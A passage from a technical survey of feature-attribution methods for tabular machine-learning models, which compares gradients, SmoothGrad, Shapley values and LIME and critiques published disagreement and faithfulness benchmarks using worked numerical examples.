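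Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, describe the bound as a way to screen out unimportant inputs that takes little computation. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2023) uses the bound because computing Sobol indices directly could take too many model evaluations. Roustant and colleagues show that the bound is exact for the sum of two standard normal features. However, the bound depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the same model took percentiles and converted them back internally, every prediction and both Sobol indices would stay the same, but the mean squared gradients would be infinite because one percentile point covers an ever larger distance towards the tails.

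*Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) notes that the bounds can be too high, especially for interactions between features. Weighting the squared gradients differently in different places can lower the bounds, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a general version that allows such weights. For example, weighting each squared gradient by 1/φ(xⱼ)² and dividing the result by π² lowers feature 1's bound from 0.448 to 0.288 but raises feature 2's from 0.046 to 0.051.

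### The running example side by side

The table lists the main attributions for f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂). The first five rows apply to the input (0.5, 0) and the last three to the whole dataset.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.0005 | 0.199 | How fast does the output change for a tiny change in the feature? |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.178 | What is the slope over changes of about half a standard deviation? |
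| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.250 | 0 | How much does the feature add compared with an average row? |
| Shapley values | 0.250 | 0 | How much does the feature add compared with rows drawn from the data? |
| Default LIME, four bins | 0.30 | −0.08 or +0.08 | How much higher is the output in this bin than in the others? |
| Permutation importance | 0.111 | 0.042 | How much does the loss rise after shuffling the column? |
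| Mean absolute gradient | 0.198 | 0.141 | How steep is the output on average? |
| Mean change after replacing the column with its average | 0.230 | 0.125 | How far do predictions move without the column's information? |

Only the vanilla gradient puts feature 2 first at the input (0.5, 0), but the local methods disagree much more over the whole dataset. The next table shows how often two methods put the same feature first, using exact scores and ignoring signs. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

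| Pair of methods | Rows with the same top feature |
|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 67% |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5, and Shapley values | 48% |
| Vanilla gradient and Shapley values | 14% |

Gradients rank feature 1 first near its switch, where the slope is steep, while Shapley values rank it first away from the switch, where its term is furthest from its average. The methods therefore disagree strongly even though the model is correct, the features are independent and no method has sampling error.

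### Six measures of disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about explanations that conflict. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most counted a different set of top features, a different order or a different sign as a disagreement. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

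| Measure | What it measures | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank and with the same sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0 |
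| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.50 |

The last column gives the expected value for random rankings and signs when k is 5 out of 7 features, as in Krishna and colleagues' main results. Two sets of five features out of seven always share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. They call a disagreement non-trivial if rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. The 0.75 threshold is barely above chance for feature agreement but far above it for rank agreement.

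The study used two tabular datasets. COMPAS has 4,937 defendants and seven features, and the task is to predict whether the COMPAS software rated a defendant as high risk. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on each dataset. They applied LIME and KernelSHAP to all four models, and the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to only the logistic regression and neural network. Methods that need sampling used 2,000 samples, because taking more did not change the explanations significantly.

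SmoothGrad agreed strongly with the vanilla gradient but consistently disagreed with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which agreed strongly with each other. For the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several rows.

A linear model can produce the same split. With weights of 2 and 1 and feature values of 0.1 and 3, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad both give 2 and 1. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline both give 0.2 and 3, which reverses the order of the two features. These pairings held for both the logistic regression and the network, so model complexity can't be their main cause.

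Agreement was often lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this may be because German Credit has more features. Chance levels support this explanation, since random rankings of 20 features have a rank agreement of only 0.05. The German Credit network also had a test accuracy of 64%, which is lower than the roughly 70% it would have achieved by calling every applicant a good risk.

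They also suggest that the methods disagree more on complex models because each may give a different false explanation. The methods did disagree about as much on the network as on the logistic regression, or more. But a nonlinear model's slope varies from place to place, so even accurate methods will disagree more if they cover different neighbourhoods.

The average scores for the tabular datasets appear only as coloured grids, but *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives some figures for SmoothGrad. They trained networks with three hidden layers on a seven-feature table of California house prices. SmoothGrad and LIME had a pairwise rank agreement of 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

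On the same networks, the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients agreed on 87% of pairs. This seems to contradict Krishna and colleagues, probably because the two groups used different versions of Integrated Gradients. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe it as the average gradient along the path, without the final multiplication by the feature's distance from the baseline. If their code does the same, their version measures a slope, like the vanilla gradient.

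### How data scientists chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs and, after noticing a disagreement, chose which explanation to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and gradient times input in 7%. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Participants choosing between the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad picked SmoothGrad or neither.

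About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring a method were about its theory or publication date, and another third were about which explanation looked more intuitive. In a further 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better for tables. One participant preferred SmoothGrad because it is "often considered improved version of grad". This is a weak reason, because SmoothGrad describes larger changes, while the vanilla gradient is exactly right about small ones.

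The study's design encouraged this kind of answer. The prompts gave no purpose for the explanation, so "it depends" was arguably the best response. The instructions also told participants that a high positive score meant the feature "contributed greatly" to the prediction. That is wrong for the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, whose scores are slopes.

Of the 19 participants who used explanations at work, 14 said they encountered such conflicts there. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% who used ad hoc rules or were unsure therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

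### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on COMPAS and also found disagreement. They argue that it arises mainly because the methods measure effects differently, and they used simulated data to test this. One of their examples has the outcome

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. They sort the methods into four groups by what they explain. For a row with X₂ = 2 and a perfect model, the groups give feature 2 these scores:

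| Group | Examples | What the score describes | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad | Sensitivity of the output | 1 |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input | Contribution compared with zero | 2 |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline | Contribution compared with a chosen baseline | 0 |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for networks | Contribution compared with the average prediction | 0 |

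Every score in the table is correct. Changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, so two methods' scores for a feature can correlate perfectly across rows even when the methods rank the features within a row differently. X₁, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, outranks X₂ in only 14% of rows with a zero baseline but in 50% with a mean baseline.

To test the effect of data preparation, Koenen and Wright simulated tables with 12 equally strong features and trained networks on them, repeating each setting 200 times. They again measured the correlation between attributions and true effects. For numeric columns, they compared raw values, standardised values and values divided by the largest absolute value. With raw or divided values, methods that use zero as the baseline became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complicated.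 Standardising the columns, or using the mean as the baseline, corrected most of this decline.

Categorical columns followed a similar pattern. Numbering the categories made methods with a zero baseline less accurate, because zero is not a neutral value for such codes. With one-hot encoding or standardised numeric columns, most methods outside the prediction-sensitive group agreed with one another. No choice of scaling or encoding made SmoothGrad's scores follow the true contributions. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement, but SmoothGrad has no baseline. It disagrees with the other methods because it measures the slope of the model's output rather than each feature's contribution to that output.

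Another simulation varied the strength of the effects. The Shapley-based methods tended to be the most accurate for weak and medium effects. Gradient times input gave only moderate correlations for nonlinear effects and did poorly even when those effects were strong.

They also compared how well local scores identify globally important features, using the earlier simulation of 20 features, half of them useless. With little training data, SmoothGrad did even better than the vanilla gradient on nonlinear effects. It did worse on categorical features, probably because the noise smoothed their gradients too much. Shapley-based methods were the most reliable outside the prediction-sensitive group, but they beat both gradient methods only on nonlinear effects with plenty of training data.

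Separating useful features from useless ones is easier than ranking the useful ones. In the running example, feature 1 ranks first in 22% of rows for the vanilla gradient, 55% for SmoothGrad at σ = 0.5 and 92% for Shapley values. If we ranked features by how often they come first, the vanilla gradient would contradict permutation importance about which feature matters more, although all of these methods correctly show that the model uses both features.

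Koenen and Wright's simulations have no correlated features or interactions and use only numeric outcomes. Correlated features would probably increase disagreement, because methods that sample unrealistic rows would also differ in how much they depend on the network's extrapolation.

### Columns in a relational database

In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) compared global explanations of models that read several linked tables. They used databases of clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, each with one classification task and one regression task (predicting a number). They trained two kinds of network on all eight tasks, one that passes messages between linked rows and one based on a transformer.

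The comparison covers four methods. Single-column ablation replaces a column with its mean or most frequent value and measures how much the predictions change. Two other methods estimate Shapley values for the same kind of change, one by sampling orderings of the columns and the other with KernelSHAP. Mask learning searches for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions.

In regression, the first three methods ranked the columns very similarly, but all the methods agreed less in classification. Mask learning often disagreed with the others, which makes sense because it searches for a sufficient set of columns instead of scoring each column separately. When two columns carry the same information, that set needs only one of them. Ablation was much faster than the Shapley estimates, with a median speed-up of 9.3 times over KernelSHAP, which was 37 times faster than sampling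 orderings.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute the gap between regression and classification to the type of task but don't establish why it arises. It may arise because they measured changes in probability for the classifiers. A confident classifier's probability may barely move until several columns change together, which would make single-column ablation disagree with Shapley values. With only four tasks of each type, the gap could also come from the particular targets.

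The study provides little evidence on how far permutation importance and SmoothGrad agree, because Levi-Yosefi and colleagues left out gradient methods on the grounds that categories, dates and text have no natural derivative. Their ablation method is related to permutation importance but doesn't shuffle values or use labels. It can therefore give a high score to a column that the model uses badly, as average gradients can.

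### Error or different questions

Krishna and colleagues worry that data scientists may be relying on misleading explanations. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, instead treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because the two follow from different assumptions.

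The evidence suggests that families of methods disagree because they measure different things. Slopes and contributions differ even in a linear model, where nothing needs approximating. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to make random error small, and the pairs of methods that agreed were the ones theory predicts. In the running example, the conflict between the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad reveals a steep change within about half a standard deviation of the input.

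Some disagreements, however, are plainly errors. The two Shapley methods in the database study estimate the same values, yet they ranked columns differently on several tasks, mostly below the top few. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues checked that both had converged and attribute the differences to the estimation methods. But where two estimates of the same value differ, at least one must be inaccurate.

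Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of columns in each table by adding random ones, then checked how often a random column ranked among the top five features. On a bank marketing dataset, this happened in 43% of rows for SmoothGrad and 1% for the vanilla gradient. On the housing data, the figures were 0.3% and 0%. SmoothGrad may have correctly described how the network responds to noisy copies of a row that lie outside the training data, but its ranking would still mislead an analyst who used it to identify useful columns.

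Comparing methods that should agree is a better check for errors. On a continuous model, SmoothGrad and C-LIME with the same noise must converge to the same scores, so a lasting gap points to too few samples or a bug. Integrated Gradients scores must sum to the change in the model's output. Running SmoothGrad twice with different random seeds tests for sampling error without relying on another method's assumptions. By contrast, a gap between SmoothGrad and Shapley values is not evidence that either is wrong.

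Agreement is weak evidence too, because methods can share a flaw. SmoothGrad and C-LIME, for example, will agree perfectly about a network's behaviour on impossible rows. Developers can also train a network so that its explanations agree, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did by rewarding correlation between the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients. On the housing data, agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, while test accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. The explanations agreed more because the network had changed, so the higher agreement doesn't show whether the original explanations were accurate.

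## Benchmarks of faithfulness on tabular data

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model computes. Researchers score it by comparing the attribution with a known answer, by changing the features it ranks highest and measuring the change in output, or by retraining the model without those features. Each test assumes a definition of importance, and an attribution method that uses the same definition has a large advantage.

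### What each test rewards

The known answer in a benchmark can be a list of slopes or a list of contributions, and these can differ even in a linear model. Gradients will do well when measured against slopes, and Shapley values when measured against contributions.

Tests that change features also come in two kinds. In a linear model with weight wⱼ on feature j, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the feature changes the output by 0.80 × |wⱼ|σ on average, so if σ is the same for every column, ranking features by slope scores best. Replacing the feature with zero changes the output by |wⱼxⱼ|, so ranking features by their contribution relative to a baseline of zero scores best.

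Retraining tests such as ROAR, the image benchmark described earlier, measure how much information about the label is lost when a feature is removed. A feature that the original model relied on heavily may therefore look unimportant if a correlated column can replace it.

The running example, f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂), shows how much the choice matters. The table gives each test's score for each feature. Every row except the last is for the input (0.5, 0).

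| Test | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | 0.0005 | 0.199 |
| True contribution compared with the average | 0.250 | 0 |
| Mean change in output after noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |
| Mean change in output after noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| Change in output after replacing the feature with its mean | 0.250 | 0 |
| Rise in squared loss after retraining without the feature, all rows | 0.056 | 0.021 |

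All six tests use the same model and the same two attributions. The vanilla gradient ranks feature 2 first, which is right for the true-slope and small-noise tests but wrong for the other four. SmoothGrad at σ = 0.5 ranks feature 1 first, so it is wrong for the true-slope and small-noise tests and right for the rest.

### Coefficients as the known answer

Chirag Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, tested SmoothGrad and five other methods on eight tabular datasets, one of them synthetic. (Sushant Agarwal led the paper that links LIME and SmoothGrad.) The results below are from the benchmark's 2024 revision. The datasets range from 768 patients to 102,209 borrowers, and each has a logistic regression and a small neural network to explain. The researchers scored explanations for up to 1,000 test rows per dataset.

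For the logistic regressions, they took the coefficients as the correct explanation. They also measured a prediction gap, which is the average change in the predicted probability after adding noise to the top-ranked features. They averaged it over every possible number of top features, and a larger gap is better. These are the results for HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 home-equity credit applications with 23 features:

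| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The perfect scores follow from the definitions. The gradient of a logistic regression's logit is its list of coefficients, and the gradient of its probability ranks the features the same way. In SmoothGrad, the gradient at each noisy copy of the input is the coefficients multiplied by a positive number, so the average also ranks the features correctly, and a lower score would have pointed to a bug. Integrated Gradients also scores 1.000, but only because Agarwal and colleagues turned off its final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, which leaves an average of gradients.

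SHAP's score of 0.291 also follows from the definitions. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, Shapley values equal gradient times input, which has the same score. If the researchers had taken these products as the truth, gradient times input would have scored 1.000. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad would have scored 0.291, because rank correlation is symmetric.

SHAP's score also varies widely between datasets, from −0.053 on the borrowers to 0.868 on the synthetic data, even though every model is a logistic regression. Multiplying the coefficients by the feature values hardly changes their order when the values in a row are similar, but can change it a lot when they differ. The score therefore depends more on how the columns are distributed than on how well SHAP works.

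### Small noise on neural networks

The neural networks are a more useful test because their slopes vary across inputs, so SmoothGrad can differ from the vanilla gradient. They have two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. They have no coefficients to compare the explanations with, so Agarwal and colleagues used only the change in predictions. The table shows the prediction gap, where higher is better.

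| Dataset | Random | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.117 |
| HELOC | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| Adult Income | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| COMPAS | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
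| Pima diabetes | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient never differ by more than 0.001 in faithfulness, and both do far better than random scores. The standard errors are between 0.003 and 0.007. The differences are equally small on a companion measure, which adds noise to the features ranked lowest.

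This result is stronger than it looks because the test should favour SmoothGrad. The researchers scaled every column to run from 0 to 1 and used a noise width of 0.1 for both SmoothGrad and the test. In 1,000 rows of a standard normal column, a tenth of the range is about 0.65 standard deviations. In the running example, noise of that width changes the output by an average of 0.112 when added to feature 1, which SmoothGrad ranks first, and by 0.092 when added to feature 2, which the vanilla gradient ranks first. If the networks often had switches like feature 1's, SmoothGrad should have won clearly. Most likely, these small networks bend too little over a tenth of the range for smoothing to change the ranking much. Some changes in ranking could still go undetected, because swapping two features with similar slopes hardly affects the score, and all methods tie once the noise reaches every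 feature.

The theory also predicts LIME's near-tie with SmoothGrad. The benchmark's version of LIME adds Gaussian noise to the row, rather than sorting values into bins, and fits a linear model to the outputs. This makes it close to C-LIME, the simplified version that matches SmoothGrad on continuous models.

SHAP does barely better than random scores on HELOC and slightly worse on Adult Income. These results aren't alarming because the test uses small noise, so it measures slopes rather than contributions. Only on German Credit did SHAP outscore the vanilla gradient, by 0.063 to 0.056. One-hot encoding expands this dataset from 20 features to 60 columns. The gradient may do worse there because training doesn't determine a network's slope between the two values of a yes-or-no column.

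The synthetic dataset consists of well-separated clusters, and in each cluster a random subset of the features determines the label. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model must use those features in each cluster, so the correct explanation of such a model is known. Their network was only 90% accurate, so the proof doesn't cover it, and they report only prediction gaps for it.

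### Replacing features with a baseline

Shapley values do much better when the test replaces features instead of adding a little noise. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) compared explanations on more than 50 classification and regression datasets. On each dataset, they trained a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and a neural network with three layers of 128 units, explained 1,000 test rows, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

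Four of their faithfulness metrics work in similar ways:

- Comprehensiveness is the change in the output after replacing the top 30% of features with zero.
- Sufficiency is the change after replacing everything except the top 30%, so lower is better.
- The area under the threshold curve tracks the model's performance as more and more of the top features become zero.
- Faithfulness correlation sets random groups of features to zero and correlates the change in the output with the group's total attribution.

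On the neural networks, Shapley values estimated by sampling orderings ranked first on these metrics in more than 59% of cases, and no other method exceeded 12%. The results for XGBoost were similar, although the only other methods compared were LIME and KernelSHAP, because the gradient methods don't work on trees.

Shapley sampling has an advantage on all four metrics because it averages the changes in output from replacing features, and the metrics measure almost the same thing. The meaning of the replacement value also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Sithakoul and colleagues converted each column to quantiles before training. Zero then stands for either the column's median or its lowest value, depending on the version of the conversion. They chose zero as the replacement value because it tends to give a network output near zero, and they say the effect of this choice needs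 more research.

Their results for one dataset, where the task is to predict the prices of 43,152 diamonds from nine features, show how large the differences are. Higher is better in the first two score columns, and lower is better in the last two. The sensitivity values are multiplied by 100.

| Method, neural network | Faithfulness correlation | Comprehensiveness | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
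| Shapley sampling | 0.884 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.773 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.069 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.302 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.033 |

The vanilla gradient ranks last on the first two metrics and first on the other two. Across all the datasets, it ranks first on infidelity for 45% of the neural networks. This percentage doesn't show the margins, which can be small. On the diamonds dataset, the vanilla gradient leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.002, with standard deviations of 0.003.

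### The metric that SmoothGrad should win

Infidelity measures how well an attribution g predicts the effect of random noise I on the output:

infidelity = E[(I·g − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Minimising this over g is a linear regression of the change in the output on the noise. For Gaussian noise of width σ, the best possible g is the covariance between the noisy inputs and the outputs, divided by σ². This is the C-LIME formula, so on a continuous model the best possible attribution on this metric is SmoothGrad with the same noise width and enough noisy copies. However, BEExAI doesn't include SmoothGrad.

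At the input (0.5, 0) of the running example with σ = 0.5, the infidelity is 0.018 for SmoothGrad, 0.026 for Shapley values and 0.033 for the vanilla gradient. Shapley values score better than the vanilla gradient here only because feature 1's contribution of 0.25 happens to be close to its smoothed slope of 0.242.

The benchmark also used very wide noise. Sithakoul and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to the average distance between rows of a dataset. With ten independent standardised columns, that is about 4.4 times the standard deviation of a column, so most altered rows land far outside the data. No list of slopes predicts the output well over such distances, which probably explains why the infidelity scores for the diamonds dataset are so close together.

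The benchmark's sensitivity metric records the largest difference between a row's explanation and those of points within the same distance, so it doesn't test stability under small changes. On the neural networks, the vanilla gradient ranked first in 52% of cases and Shapley sampling in 38%. On XGBoost, Shapley sampling ranked first in 62% of cases. The formula doesn't divide the difference by the size of the explanation, so a method with smaller scores can look more stable than it is. The benchmark calls the vanilla gradient robust, but these results are weak evidence for that.

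### A method that matches its own test

A newer evaluation scores a method with a metric that is almost the same calculation. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation to explain logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models on 32 classification datasets from the TabArena collection. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in the output.

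Pereira and colleagues' first faithfulness metric, whose best value is 1, replaces features with a baseline and correlates the changes in the output with the attribution. They grouped the models by F1 score, a measure that counts both false alarms and missed cases, and separated the rows that all three models classified correctly from those that all three got wrong. Across these groups, the metric averaged 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. They acknowledge that feature ablation and the metric use similar logic, which can raise the correlation.

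A second metric measures how quickly the prediction changes as features are removed in order of importance. The three methods were nearly tied on this metric. In the group of models with the lowest F1 scores, for example, their averages were 0.632, 0.634 and 0.635 on the correctly classified rows. Feature ablation's large lead therefore came mostly from the first metric.

LIME and KernelSHAP also had unfavorable settings. Each fitted its linear model to 200 altered copies of a row, but the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. A regression cannot determine 1,776 coefficients from 200 samples. LIME also used a kernel width of 0.1, which gives almost no weight to copies that differ from the row in many features. Its low scores may be due more to these settings than to the method.

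### Networks with known behaviour

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so that they knew exactly what each one computes. Each network has one kind of behaviour, and they tested whether explanations recover it. They defined each input's true attribution as the effect of replacing it with a baseline, usually zero, so the benchmark suits methods that estimate contributions. The table shows the mean squared error on 1,000 rows, averaged over five trials.

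| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| A category changes a feature's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
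| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Every method recovers a weighted sum, but most fail on at least one other behaviour. Gradient times input fails badly when a value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero does, because multiplying the gradient by zero always gives an attribution of zero. The gradient methods miss cancelled features because the cancellation sets the network's internal gradients to zero.

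Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same values, so the difference between their errors on cancelled features (0.055 and 0.470) must come mainly from estimation. Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 when a category changes a feature's weight may not be a mistake, because Shapley values split the credit for an interaction between the two features involved, and the benchmark's ground truth may divide it differently.

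Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to imitate the handwritten ones, and some of the rankings changed. Integrated Gradients' error on cancelled features fell from 0.175 to 0.060, slightly below Shapley sampling's 0.068. The researchers suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients become exactly zero. A handwritten network can therefore overstate how much a method's weakness matters in practice.

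One test uncovered an error in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value at a baseline. The implementation gave large scores to features that had no effect on the predicted class, with an average error of 62.9. Captum had applied the normalisation that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend in the wrong place. The error fell to zero when the researchers applied it correctly and explained the logits. Benchmarks with exact answers are useful for finding bugs like this, but the tabular tests don't include the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad.

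### Recovering the rule behind the data

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses networks trained on synthetic tables instead of networks written by hand. Each table has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes, and only five or six of the features affect the label. The correct attribution for a feature in a given row is the slope of the label-generating rule with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, so this benchmark again favors methods that estimate contributions.

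The paper also introduces a method, AGOP-IxG. It averages the products of all pairs of gradients over the training data to form a matrix M, keeps the strongest directions in M and multiplies each row's gradient by the result. It then multiplies each feature's entry in that product by the feature's distance from its mean. The table shows the average rank correlation with the truth over four random seeds.

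| Method | Linear rule | Sparse non-linear rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

AGOP-IxG also gave the smallest share of its total score to useless features, 6.6% for the linear rule and 40% for the rule with interactions. Random scores would give those features 75% and 70%. The method took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

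These results measure how well an explanation recovers the rule behind the data, not how faithful it is to the network. With standardised columns, gradient times input uses the same formula as the ground truth, but it reaches only 0.521 on the linear rule because the network's slopes differ from the rule's. One reason is that training constrains only the differences between logits, while these gradients come from a single logit. On the two non-linear tasks, the networks classified every training row correctly even though the labels were partly random. They had probably learned to use the irrelevant features a little, in which case a faithful explanation would give those features some weight.

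The running example shows how AGOP-IxG can misrepresent the model. At (0.5, 0), the gradients are 0.0005 and 0.199. After multiplication by M they become 0.0057 and 0.0046, so feature 1 now has the larger value. About 98% of that value comes from feature 2's slope, because both features have positive slopes throughout the data and M mixes them. This kind of averaging may help recover a general rule from an overfitted network, but it describes the network's behavior at a single input poorly.

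### Retraining on real tables

Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets, Adult Income and Credit Card Default. For each method, Katakam averaged the attributions over the training rows (only 500 for LIME, to save time), replaced the top-ranked columns (between 5% and 50% of all columns) with their means, and retrained the network. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of columns removed, so lower is better.

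| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The paper concludes that no method wins by a meaningful margin, since the largest gap on Adult Income is only about 1.7% of the score. That percentage understates the gap because the score has a narrow realistic range. If removing columns did no harm, accuracy would stay at the original 81.5% and the area would be about 0.408. Predicting the majority class for everyone is right about 75% of the time and would give an area of about 0.376. The gap of 0.0065 is about a fifth of that range.

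The credit results are harder to interpret. The original network was 77.4% accurate, but about 78% of the customers in this dataset did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would be slightly more accurate. The network therefore had almost no accuracy to lose, whichever columns were removed. A loss based on the predicted probabilities would have been a better measure than accuracy.

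On Adult Income, removing the 5% to 10% of columns that a method ranked highest raised accuracy to about 82% for four of the five methods. Katakam attributes this to redundant columns that can substitute for the removed ones. The test also lacks the random ranking that the original image experiments included, so it is unclear whether any of the five rankings is better than a random one.

### Planted variants in the UK Biobank

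The largest reported gain from SmoothGrad comes from genetics. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. Each column of the data table counts a person's copies of one variant (0, 1 or 2). The task is regression, but the attributions work the same way as for a classifier.

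The benchmark includes 400 artificial variants with planted links to height, so the correct answer is known. They are split evenly among four types: variants whose effect grows with each copy (additive), those that need only one copy (dominant), those that need two (recessive), and those that affect height only in pairs. Recall is the share of these variants that a method ranked in its top 1%. Precision was estimated by training a second network with one decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling the genotypes among people, and counting how many decoys reached the top of the ranking.

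The study reports that SmoothGrad raised average recall by about 0.16 and average precision by about 0.06. But it averaged these gains over four methods, and they are very uneven:

| Method | Recall without noise | Recall with noise | Precision without noise | Precision with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.585 | 0.588 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.403 | 0.610 | 0.768 | 0.849 |
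| DeepLIFT | 0.400 | 0.610 | 0.768 | 0.851 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.400 | 0.610 | 0.768 | 0.849 |

Adding noise to the vanilla gradient, which is what SmoothGrad usually means, made almost no difference. The gains came from adding noise to the three methods that measure contributions from a baseline. (Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients between the input and randomly drawn baselines.)

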